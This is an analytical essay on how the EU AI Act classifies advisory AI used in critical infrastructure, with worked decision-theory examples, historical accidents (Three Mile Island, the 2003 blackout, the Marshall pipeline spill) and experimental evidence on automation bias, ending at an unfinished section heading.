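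By this reasoning, an assistant's work would usually count as preparatory if it finds maintenance records, but not if it concludes from them that a pump is fit for service. Treating search as preparatory assumes that it has very little effect on the assessment that follows. Whether that is true depends on how much people's decisions change with which records the search omits and which it lists first.

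The Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a system is on the Annex III list, because it does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider could not exempt a tool that recommends valve settings by writing in the manual that an operator must approve each one. This view fits poorly with the electricity examples, where an operator's presence seems to be much of the reason a warning tool has no "direct" safety function.

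Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into smaller ones. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if they jointly have a material influence on a decision, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work together. A module that reformats data can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into something that influences individual cases.

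A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider must assess before putting the system on the market. Evidence of that purpose includes the manual, the technical documentation and the sales material. The European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes those uses. A general-purpose tool may count as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything.

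A deployer that makes a tool high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. But if operators gradually come to rely on the tool more than is described in the manual, its purpose, and therefore its risk class, has arguably not changed.

### A worked case: ranking alarms on a gas network

Suppose a gas transmission company, which its government has identified as a critical entity, buys an AI system that ranks alarms for the controller on duty. The system cannot hide an alarm or operate a valve. One night, 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes. One of them reports a small pressure drop caused by a real leak, and the system ranks it 45th.

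Whether the ranker is a safety component depends partly on how the provider describes it. If the provider promises in its brochure that controllers will find leaks sooner, the intended purpose is to reduce a safety risk, so the ranker has a safety function under the amended Act. A provider that promises only a lighter workload can argue that the system is user assistance, but the argument is weak because deciding which leak alarm a controller sees first is hard to describe as a non-safety aspect of assistance. The failure test would apply however the provider describes the system.

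Under that test, the low rank is a false negative, and the danger depends on what happens next. The ranking may make little difference if an automatic valve isolates the pipe when the pressure falls, or if the controller also has a full alarm panel and gets through all 60 alarms in time. But if only the controller can stop the leak, and reads only the first 20 alarms, the ranking in effect determines that nobody will respond.

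Under the Commission's allowance for backups, the valve would count in the provider's favour. The alarm panel would help the provider less, because the draft refers to backups that directly protect the infrastructure, and a panel only helps protect it if someone reads the panel.

The draft's examples support either answer, because the ranker resembles both the high-risk tool that supports decisions about grid stability and the outage warning that is not high-risk. Under the wording of the amended Act, the ranker is probably a safety component wherever the controller's response is the main protection against a leak.

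If so, the exemption is unlikely to apply. Sorting the alarms by time or station would be a narrow procedural task, but ranking them by urgency means judging which matter most. The controller has not completed any activity that the ranking could improve, though that would change if the controller set the priorities first and the AI then flagged inconsistencies. The condition on decision patterns might cover a tool that compares last month's responses with earlier ones, but not one that ranks live alarms. The ranking is not preparatory either, because it evaluates the alarms that the controller is about to act on.

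So how controllers use the ranker matters mainly when deciding whether it is a safety component, and the provider has to predict that use before any controller has used it. Suppose controllers read the full panel at first, as the provider assumed, but have stopped a year later. A badly ranked leak is now more dangerous. Article 6 does not require the provider to reclassify the system for that reason, although an authority could challenge the provider's original assessment.

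### The US test for clinical software

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One criterion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them. The FDA issued the final version of its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. The National Law Review notes that the agency now considers how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also recommends disclosing the software's inputs and describing in plain language how its algorithm was developed and validated. If a similar test applied to gas networks, the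 alarm ranker would probably fail, because nobody can review the basis for 60 rankings in ten minutes. A tool for planning next month's inspections might pass. But this test also concerns what the software is intended to allow, so software could pass even if the doctors using it never reviewed anything. A fully independent check would also require other evidence about the patient, beyond an explanation of how the algorithm reached its advice.

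### Automation bias and the start date

If the ranker is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions (European Commission, *Article 14*). The legislators therefore accepted that people can over-rely on a system that only informs them.

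That recognition does not affect which systems are high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a design's particular tendency to cause automation bias is not a criterion for high-risk status. If a provider correctly classifies the ranker as outside the high-risk rules, Article 14 does not apply, even if controllers over-rely on it just as much. The Act's general duty to support staff's AI literacy would still apply, but it does not require any particular level of knowledge.

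Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls causes such as workload, training and the working environment. The ranker's provider can design the screen and write the warnings, while the gas company decides how many controllers work the night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to give a simple notice, and argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias. Such measures can go too far, since controllers who see constant warnings may start to ignore correct rankings.

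The Act has a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. The Act has no equivalent requirement for critical infrastructure.

It is also unclear how an inspector would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes it as an unsolved challenge to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Technical standards could help, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management.

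The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July amendment delayed their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. The start date for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the ranker's provider sold its first unit to a private gas company in November 2027, it could keep selling the same model to such companies without meeting Article 14.

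## Can an output that only informs leave a decision unchanged?

The EU exemption for AI that does not materially influence a decision matters only if a tool can help people without changing their decisions. Decision theory gives a reason to doubt that many tools can. If an operator would do the same thing whatever a tool reported, the report has no value for that decision. A tool worth consulting must therefore be able to change some decisions, and when it is wrong it may change them for the worse.

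The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this argument in 1966. The value of information is the benefit of learning something before choosing, and analysts who set aside attitudes to risk usually measure it in money, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. To calculate it, an analyst works out the expected cost of the best choice without the information, then finds the best choice for each result the information could give and averages the costs of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is. The value is the difference between the two figures, which is zero if the same choice is best for every possible result. In a fire-alarm problem from a textbook, *The Value of Information and Control*, knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth up to 1.7 units to an agent deciding whether to check for smoke, but nothing in another version of the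 problem.

Since the argument is about possible results, a tool can be worth having even if it changes nothing on a typical day. A smoke detector that has never gone off is still useful if its owner would leave the house when it went off.

One objection is that plants buy much of their advisory AI for speed. If an engineer finds in ten seconds a record that used to take three hours to find, the tool has saved labour even if every decision comes out the same. But engineers based their decisions on what those searches found, so the decisions stay the same only as long as the tool finds what the engineer would have found.

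Stanford University's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. The reason is that an operator can always ignore a useless report. However, the result assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable the information is. An operator who misjudges its reliability can end up worse off for having received it.

### A leak detector that stays silent

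Suppose shutting down a process unit costs 1 and leaving a leak untreated costs 100. If the probability of a leak is *p*, continuing has an expected cost of 100*p*, so the operator should shut down when *p* is above 1%. If an odd gauge reading puts the probability at 5% and the operator has no other information, the operator should shut down, because continuing has an expected cost of 5.

The unit also has an AI leak detector, which can raise an alert but cannot control the equipment. It has raised no alert this afternoon. Suppose it catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 5% of afternoons without one. Out of 10,000 afternoons with this gauge reading, 500 have a leak and 9,500 do not. The detector raises no alert on 50 of the afternoons with a leak and 9,025 of those without. The probability of a leak when there is no alert is therefore 50 in 9,075, or about 0.55%, so continuing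 is right.

Suppose the detector catches only 30% of this particular kind of leak, perhaps because its training data contained few examples. It is silent on 350 of the 500 afternoons with a leak, so the probability of a leak after silence is 350 in 9,375, or about 3.7%. The operator should still shut down, as they would have without the detector, but will continue if they believe the 90% figure.

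| Catch rate for this kind of leak | Catch rate the operator believes | Leak probability after silence | Choice after silence | Average cost per afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | None | 5% (gauge only) | Shut down | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.55% | Continue | 0.59 |
| 30% | 90% | 3.7% | Continue | 3.56 |
| 30% | 30% | 3.7% | Shut down | 1.00 |

The average costs include the afternoons when the detector raises an alert and the operator shuts down. Compared with having no detector, a good one lowers the average cost by 0.41 per afternoon, and a poor one that the operator trusts raises it by 2.56. If the operator knows the detector is poor, they shut down whether it is silent or not, so it doesn't change the average cost. The operator has full control of the equipment in every row, and in the last row the plant is protected because the operator knows the catch rate.

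Silence from the detector justifies continuing only if it catches more than about 82% of leaks of this kind, and a supplier's average catch rate may not establish that. If these leaks make up a tenth of all leaks, a detector could catch 30% of them and nearly 97% of the rest and still average 90%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning it can excel at hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones. A purpose-built leak detector is a different technology, but its average could hide a similar gap.

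When the 90% detector is silent, its silence changes the right choice only if the other evidence puts the leak probability between 1% and about 8.8%. Below that range the operator would have continued anyway, and above it the operator should shut down despite the silence. Most afternoons at a well-run plant are presumably below the range, so a provider that compared operators' decisions with and without the detector over a month of ordinary shifts might find that its silence had no influence. A useful comparison would have to include cases within the range.

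Real operators can often send someone to look, an option the example leaves out. If a reliable inspection costs 0.1, it is better than an immediate shutdown when the chance of a leak is 5%. It is also worth doing when the good detector is silent, because inspecting, and shutting down if there is a leak, would cost about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for continuing without an inspection. A cheap inspection would make the detector's errors much less dangerous, but only if the operator doesn't skip it because the detector is silent.

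### Routes from information to action

An AI system can influence a choice by leaving information out of an answer, as well as by staying silent. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases. Each case contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air in the chest compressing a lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the second finding in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When told to mention only the nodule, no model reported the second finding.

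That last result is simple obedience, but a user could easily ask for a work-up without meaning to exclude an emergency. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving cases. The four models are also no longer current, and a flagship model in a wider set of seven reliably reported dangers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a plant's assistant would omit a danger, although it could still do so. An engineer who asks for a pump's vibration history might get an accurate summary that leaves out a seal leak described in the same records. Fixing this may take fairly little effort. In 24 test cases, a separate model that reviewed each case with an open-ended question restored every omitted finding.

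The order of a list matters when people run out of time or attention. The alarm ranker on the gas network displayed all 60 alarms and influenced the controller only by ranking the leak 45th.

A suggested cause can change a decision by giving the operator a reason to discount evidence. Suppose the leak detector displays "possible gauge drift" instead of staying silent. The message doesn't mention leaks or recommend anything, but the gauge reading was the operator's only reason for putting the leak probability at 5%. If leaks are present on 0.5% of ordinary afternoons, an operator who accepts the explanation will go back to 0.5% and keep the unit running.

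Seeing a number can pull people's own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. An operator who would have guessed 3% might settle on 0.8% after an AI system displays 0.2%. The operator may feel that 0.8% is an independent judgement because it is four times the displayed figure, but it is on the other side of the shutdown threshold from 3%.

A correct alert does not help if it arrives too late for anyone to act. An early diagnosis may affect which evidence the operator looks for. For example, an operator who has already read "sensor fault" may check the sensor and not the pipe.

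A detector's silence is also ambiguous. The detector may have checked and found nothing, it may not be designed to find this kind of fault, or it may have crashed. A crashed detector is silent whether or not there is a leak, so its silence should leave the leak probability at 5%. If the screen looks the same in all three cases, the operator cannot tell how reassuring the silence should be.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

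Three well-documented accidents involved systems that informed people and left the relevant decisions to them, though none of the systems was modern AI. Accident investigations can show how people come to follow wrong output, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do. Investigators study the cases that went badly, and nobody counts the shifts on which the same light or alarm was right, or was wrong and an operator noticed.

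On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a control room light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They did not heed other signs that it was open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

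The light accurately showed the signal but was misleading about the valve's position. If the operators had known the valve was open, they would almost certainly have closed the block valve, a second valve that could stop the flow. A relief valve also stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor. Staff closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences, although that plant was running at only 9% power.

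The emergency cooling system at Three Mile Island started automatically. The operators then cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, because a water-level reading led them to think that the reactor's cooling system was filling up. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Automatic systems may start correctly whatever a screen displays, but misinformed people can still turn them down, which weakens the argument that automatic protection will limit the harm from bad advice.

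The NRC describes other instruments as giving inadequate or misleading information, so it would be unfair to say the operators simply trusted a light over good evidence. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed once. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that leaving the emergency cooling on would have kept the event small, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It also criticised the training and the emergency procedures, so the light was only one of several causes.

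### The silent alarms before the 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, ran its grid with software that collected measurements and raised an alarm when important equipment changed condition. Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm function stalled. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, explains that the rest of the system generally went on collecting valid data and that operators could still control equipment through it. But they no longer had alarms to direct their attention. The software could not warn them that its alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in satisfactory condition.

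Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them, but other people called. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility had already reported that a line between the two systems had briefly tripped. A FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own system had no record of the event. The task force found that operators used their outdated information to discount what others were telling them. False silence cancels a gauge's warning in the leak example, and here it also gave people a reason to reject true reports from outside.

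Other displays failed in ways that were easy to overlook. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59. Chart recorders kept running but drew a flat line at the last valid reading, which could look like a steady grid. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about failing servers, but there is no sign that they told the control room. They restarted one server at 15:08, believed this had fixed the problem, and did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

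FirstEnergy and its neighbours began to realise how serious the situation was at around 15:46. By then, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. The blackout reached 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004).

Working alarms would have given the operators a chance. In the task force's simulations, the grid was within its limits until the first of the three lines failed at 15:05, about 40 minutes before the situation became desperate. But FirstEnergy poorly understood its own grid's weaknesses, and nobody can know whether its operators would have acted in time. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch over the utilities, also had monitoring tools out of service for most of the afternoon.

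NERC, the North American reliability organisation, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. That is reasonable as a judgement about responsibility, since people had neglected to trim trees and had run the control room without anything to warn operators when the alarms failed. It is also compatible with the value-of-information argument, which only requires that the operators might have decided differently if they had known what was happening.

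### The leak alarms at Marshall

A crude-oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on 25 July 2010. Leak-detection software, which compared expected flow with metered flow, raised the alarm reserved for the largest leaks three minutes after the first pressure alarms. Yet the control room did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

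Analysts interpreted these alarms for the operators. The one on duty concluded that the cause was column separation, a pocket of vapour in a partly filled pipe, which can produce similar readings. The alarm then cleared, as such alarms did whenever a shutdown stopped the flow, and the operators were no longer concerned. The next morning a new shift restarted the pipeline twice and received many more alarms. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation and told a shift leader that the alarm was "false". The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of all the oil spilled.

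The NTSB concluded that the second analyst had no authority to lead but became the "de facto team leader" because the others accepted the analyst's diagnosis. Part of the analyst's influence came from a recommendation to restart with more pumping power. But the diagnosis made a restart seem sensible, since nobody would have increased the pumping if they had believed that the pipe was broken.

The staff had plenty of evidence against column separation. During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after almost an hour the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons. Under Enbridge's procedures, a gap of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak. Pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station stayed close to zero, and the land there was too flat for column separation to be likely. The operator himself said the pipeline might be leaking. Enbridge also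 required staff to shut down a pipeline if they could not explain a problem within ten minutes, a rule it had adopted after a 1991 rupture that staff had also mistaken for column separation.

Marshall is a poor example of people believing a machine too readily, because the software was right and people discounted its warnings. Earlier false alarms partly explain their response. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Kuprewicz estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. But under the costs in the leak example, an alarm that is right one time in 100 is exactly at the threshold for a shutdown. Real costs differ, but even a very unreliable alarm can justify a shutdown when other evidence, such as missing oil, also suggests a leak.

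The staff may also have relied on the wrong history. One analyst said that three out of five calls in a typical shift turned out to be column separation, but that figure covered the whole control centre. This pipeline had produced only three such alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall. The general figure may therefore have been a poor guide to this alarm, as a detector's average catch rate can be for an unusual leak.

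A regional manager also took the lack of phone calls to the company as a reason to doubt that there was a leak, since the weather was good enough for people to notice one. But residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since the previous evening. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room had tried to check with people in the area.

Information had also influenced Enbridge's earlier decision to leave the cracked section in the ground. In 2005 an inspection device travelling through the pipe measured the crack that later failed. Enbridge treated the depth reading as exact, although the device had a tolerance of ±0.02 inches. It also used the device's wall thickness reading of 0.285 inches instead of the nominal 0.25 inches. The NTSB later repeated the calculation and found that correcting either choice, or allowing for corrosion around the crack,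 would have put the section on the excavation list.

The defect's label also mattered. A junior analyst at the inspection company classified it as a "crack-field", a cluster of small cracks, but a supervisor changed this to "crack-like", meaning a single crack. Enbridge's policy was to dig up any crack field whose longest crack was over 2.5 inches. This one had a 3.5-inch crack, so Enbridge would probably have excavated it under the original label. The measurements and the label went straight into the company's rules for deciding where to dig. The engineers had no estimate of their own for the figures to distort, so this was not anchoring in the strict sense.

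Pipeline companies were already interested in automating the analyst's work. A 2007 industry standard described software to evaluate the cause of a leak alarm as desirable. Such software would count as information support. It might well have done better than the analysts at Marshall, since it could have checked the terrain and the alarm history every time. But if it had diagnosed column separation, as the analysts did, the operators would have had the same reason to restart the pipeline.

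## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Experiments have produced very different rates. Students monitoring simulated flight instruments followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong directions, while pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate in about 7% of cases. The rates differ partly because the people and tasks differed, and partly because researchers divided by different totals. Most of these machines also improved people's performance when their advice was right, and that benefit has to be weighed against the harm from their errors.

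### How researchers measure over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, researchers give participants a series of cases and an aid that is usually right. In a few cases, they set the aid to be wrong or silent, but participants can find the right answer in another source, such as a gauge or an X-ray image. The researchers count how often participants follow wrong advice (commission errors) or miss a problem the aid did not flag (omission errors).

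People also make mistakes without a machine's advice, so a good experiment has a control group that works through the same cases without it. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 experiment of this type, in which researchers in Japan randomly assigned 22 physicians to read 16 written cases with or without an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. The design is sound, but with 11 physicians in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

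Another method compares each participant's answers before and after seeing the AI's answer. Researchers count how often a correct answer became wrong after wrong advice, which is called a negative consultation, and how often the reverse happened. A negative consultation can occur only when the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, so the rate is much lower when calculated over all consultations than over those cases alone.

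When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer estimates that a pipe has lost 20% of its wall thickness, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the engineer had ignored the AI and 1 if the engineer had adopted its figure.

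People can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. Suppose an inspector answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Without seeing each other's answers, they would agree on 74% of the questions, because both would be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. The inspector would also give the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions the AI got wrong. A researcher who counted those matches as wrong advice followed would report a 20% rate, even though the inspector never saw the advice.

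Deliberate agreement can be sensible too. If the inspector cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, accepting all of them raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, even though it means following all the wrong advice. Agreement becomes over-reliance if a gauge or a second look would have shown that an answer was probably wrong. The early experiments therefore gave participants other instruments to consult.

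### Pilots and a false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment with pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the set-up. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. One display showed a false message about an engine fire. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available.

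Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false message. Their answers to a questionnaire afterwards did not match what they had done.

This rate is about as high as an experiment can produce, and the participants were professionals. However, an engine fire is an unusual case. Ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board, while shutting down a healthy engine is usually survivable, so a pilot might reasonably act on a fairly low probability of fire. The leak detector example had the same imbalance, which justified a shutdown at a probability of only 1%. Acting without checking the other indicators is harder to defend, because they could have shown that there was probably no fire.

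Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain the result better than blind faith in computers. Pilots who have not been following events closely may assume that they missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. An operator who was busy elsewhere when a diagnosis appeared on the screen could easily think the same way.

### Monitoring with and without an aid

The fire experiment could not show whether the aid also made people less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she and her colleagues published in 1999 that tested this directly. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

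The task included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong direction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always accurate.

| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
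| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong direction from the aid | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the control group missed 3% of the same events. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students followed the aid over the gauges even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that about 82% of its directions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and all of them remembered that the gauges were perfectly accurate. Students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, and fewer if they thought it gave wrong directions more often.

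Skitka then investigated whether people fail to look at the other instruments, or look at them and believe the computer anyway. In one of three written exercises, 61 students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. For some, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal; for the others, it reported no problem while the gauges indicated overheating. The students knew how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.04. The other two exercises, about an aircraft and a car, also showed no general preference for the computer.

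The supervisors tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. This preference for caution led them to side against the computer as often as with it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check the advice. If so, showing the contrary reading next to the advice may reduce these errors considerably.

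But checking took almost no effort in the written exercises, because the students had both readings in front of them, exact reliability figures and nothing else to do. In later experiments, some people looked at a contrary reading and still discounted it or failed to take it in, so a better display would not prevent every error.

Skitka repeated the flying task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring and also solved multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. A second person may add little protection when both people are waiting for the same aid to alert them.

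### The error rate at which the benefit disappears

Despite these errors, the students with the aid scored about five points higher overall. Readers can use the table to calculate how often the aid could have been wrong before it stopped being useful.

When the aid was right, it raised the average score from 71.85 to 83.03 over 88 events, a gain of about 0.127 correct responses per event. When it was wrong or silent, the score fell from about 11.82 to 5.64 over 12 events, a loss of about 0.515 per event. If the aid is wrong on a share *e* of events, the net benefit per event is:

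0.127 × (1 − *e*) − 0.515 × *e*

The aid breaks even when its error rate, *e*, is about 20%. The actual rate was 12%, so the aid was still worth having. The break-even rate would be about 25% if all the errors were missed events and about 16% if they were all wrong directions, because the students were more likely to be misled by a wrong direction than by silence.

The scoring probably makes these break-even rates too low. The control group received no wrong directions to follow, and the totals imply that it got full marks on those six events. On the events that the aid failed to announce, any response, even an incorrect one, counted as noticing the event. Stricter marking of the control group on these events would probably have reduced its advantage.

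The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. At the actual error rate of 12%, the aid prevented about 11 errors per 100 events and caused about six. The benefit would therefore disappear if the average error it caused did more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average error it prevented. If each error it caused did ten times as much harm, the break-even error rate would fall to about 2.4%. An AI system that helps engineers with many small tasks but occasionally leads them to miss a serious fault could do more harm than good, even if its average accuracy is high.

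Finally, the calculation assumes that people rely on the aid equally at every error rate. They would probably check its advice more if it were wrong a third of the time. A very accurate aid would cause fewer errors overall, but people might hardly check it and so catch a smaller share of them.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the most controlled evidence about professionals, partly because researchers can give many clinicians the same case, with a known diagnosis. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computerised advice across several specialties. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that consulting the advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one 6% to 11% of the time. It also cites a meta-analysis in which erroneous advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if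 clinicians are wrong in 20% of cases without advice, erroneous advice would raise that to about 25%.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested both good and bad advice in a larger study. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw nine written cases, two of them without AI to establish a baseline, according to HealthDay (2023). The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations showing which parts of an image the model had used.

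AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline with a standard model and its explanations, but fell by more than 11 points with a systematically biased model. Explanations reduced that loss only to about nine points. Some of them made the model's fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' performance barely recovered, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

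A clinician who sees such an explanation still has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and make a new diagnosis. The explanation may help with the first step but does little for the last. Explanations may also add little when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations took it to 88.5%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

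In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues looked at how individual experts changed their minds. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI was a working detection program, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. One type of DNA test requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 right ones wrong.

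The AI improved the estimates on average, but the judgements that switched to match it got worse more often than they got better. Both can be true because a small move near 25% can change the classification, while a large improvement far from 25% doesn't. Industrial decisions often depend on thresholds too, such as the crack length at which Enbridge's policy required it to dig up a pipe. An AI tool's effect on average measurement error may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the decision.

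The study's figure of 7% is the 38 cases in which experts gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice, divided by all 560 estimates. The rate must be higher among only the cases where the expert had been right and the advice was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, the experts would have followed the advice in a quarter of them. But estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely, and the experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29, may have been ordinary inconsistency.

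The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Moving about halfway towards advice can be reasonable if the advice is independent and well-intentioned, so an average weight near 0.5 does not prove over-reliance. The experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own, which is more worrying. Their confidence also rose with AI support, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

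Trials with language models have raised similar concerns. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with AI training could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations with errors. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. For the physicians' top choice of diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

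The trial shows that trained physicians do worse with wrong AI advice than with right advice, even when they are free to ignore it. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare AI, misreads the 14-point gap as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the group that received it. Only a third group without AI could show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done alone.

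A randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used AI-trained physicians. It assigned 72 of them to evaluate six cases with language-model recommendations and tested a prompt designed to reduce automation bias. Its stated aim is for physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. This is a better aim than reducing agreement, because physicians could agree less by rejecting good recommendations.

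The percentages from medicine will not transfer directly to industrial plants. A physician reading a written case usually has only the text and perhaps an image. A plant operator may have other instruments, a colleague and time to send someone to look, which should make wrong advice easier to catch. But participants in experiments often see several errors within an hour, which gives them a reason to be suspicious, while a plant's AI system might be right for months before its first serious error. The finding most likely to carry over is that qualified people can lose accuracy because of advice they are free to reject. Studies with operators and inspectors are a better guide to the rates in industry.

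### Are experts less vulnerable in their own jobs?

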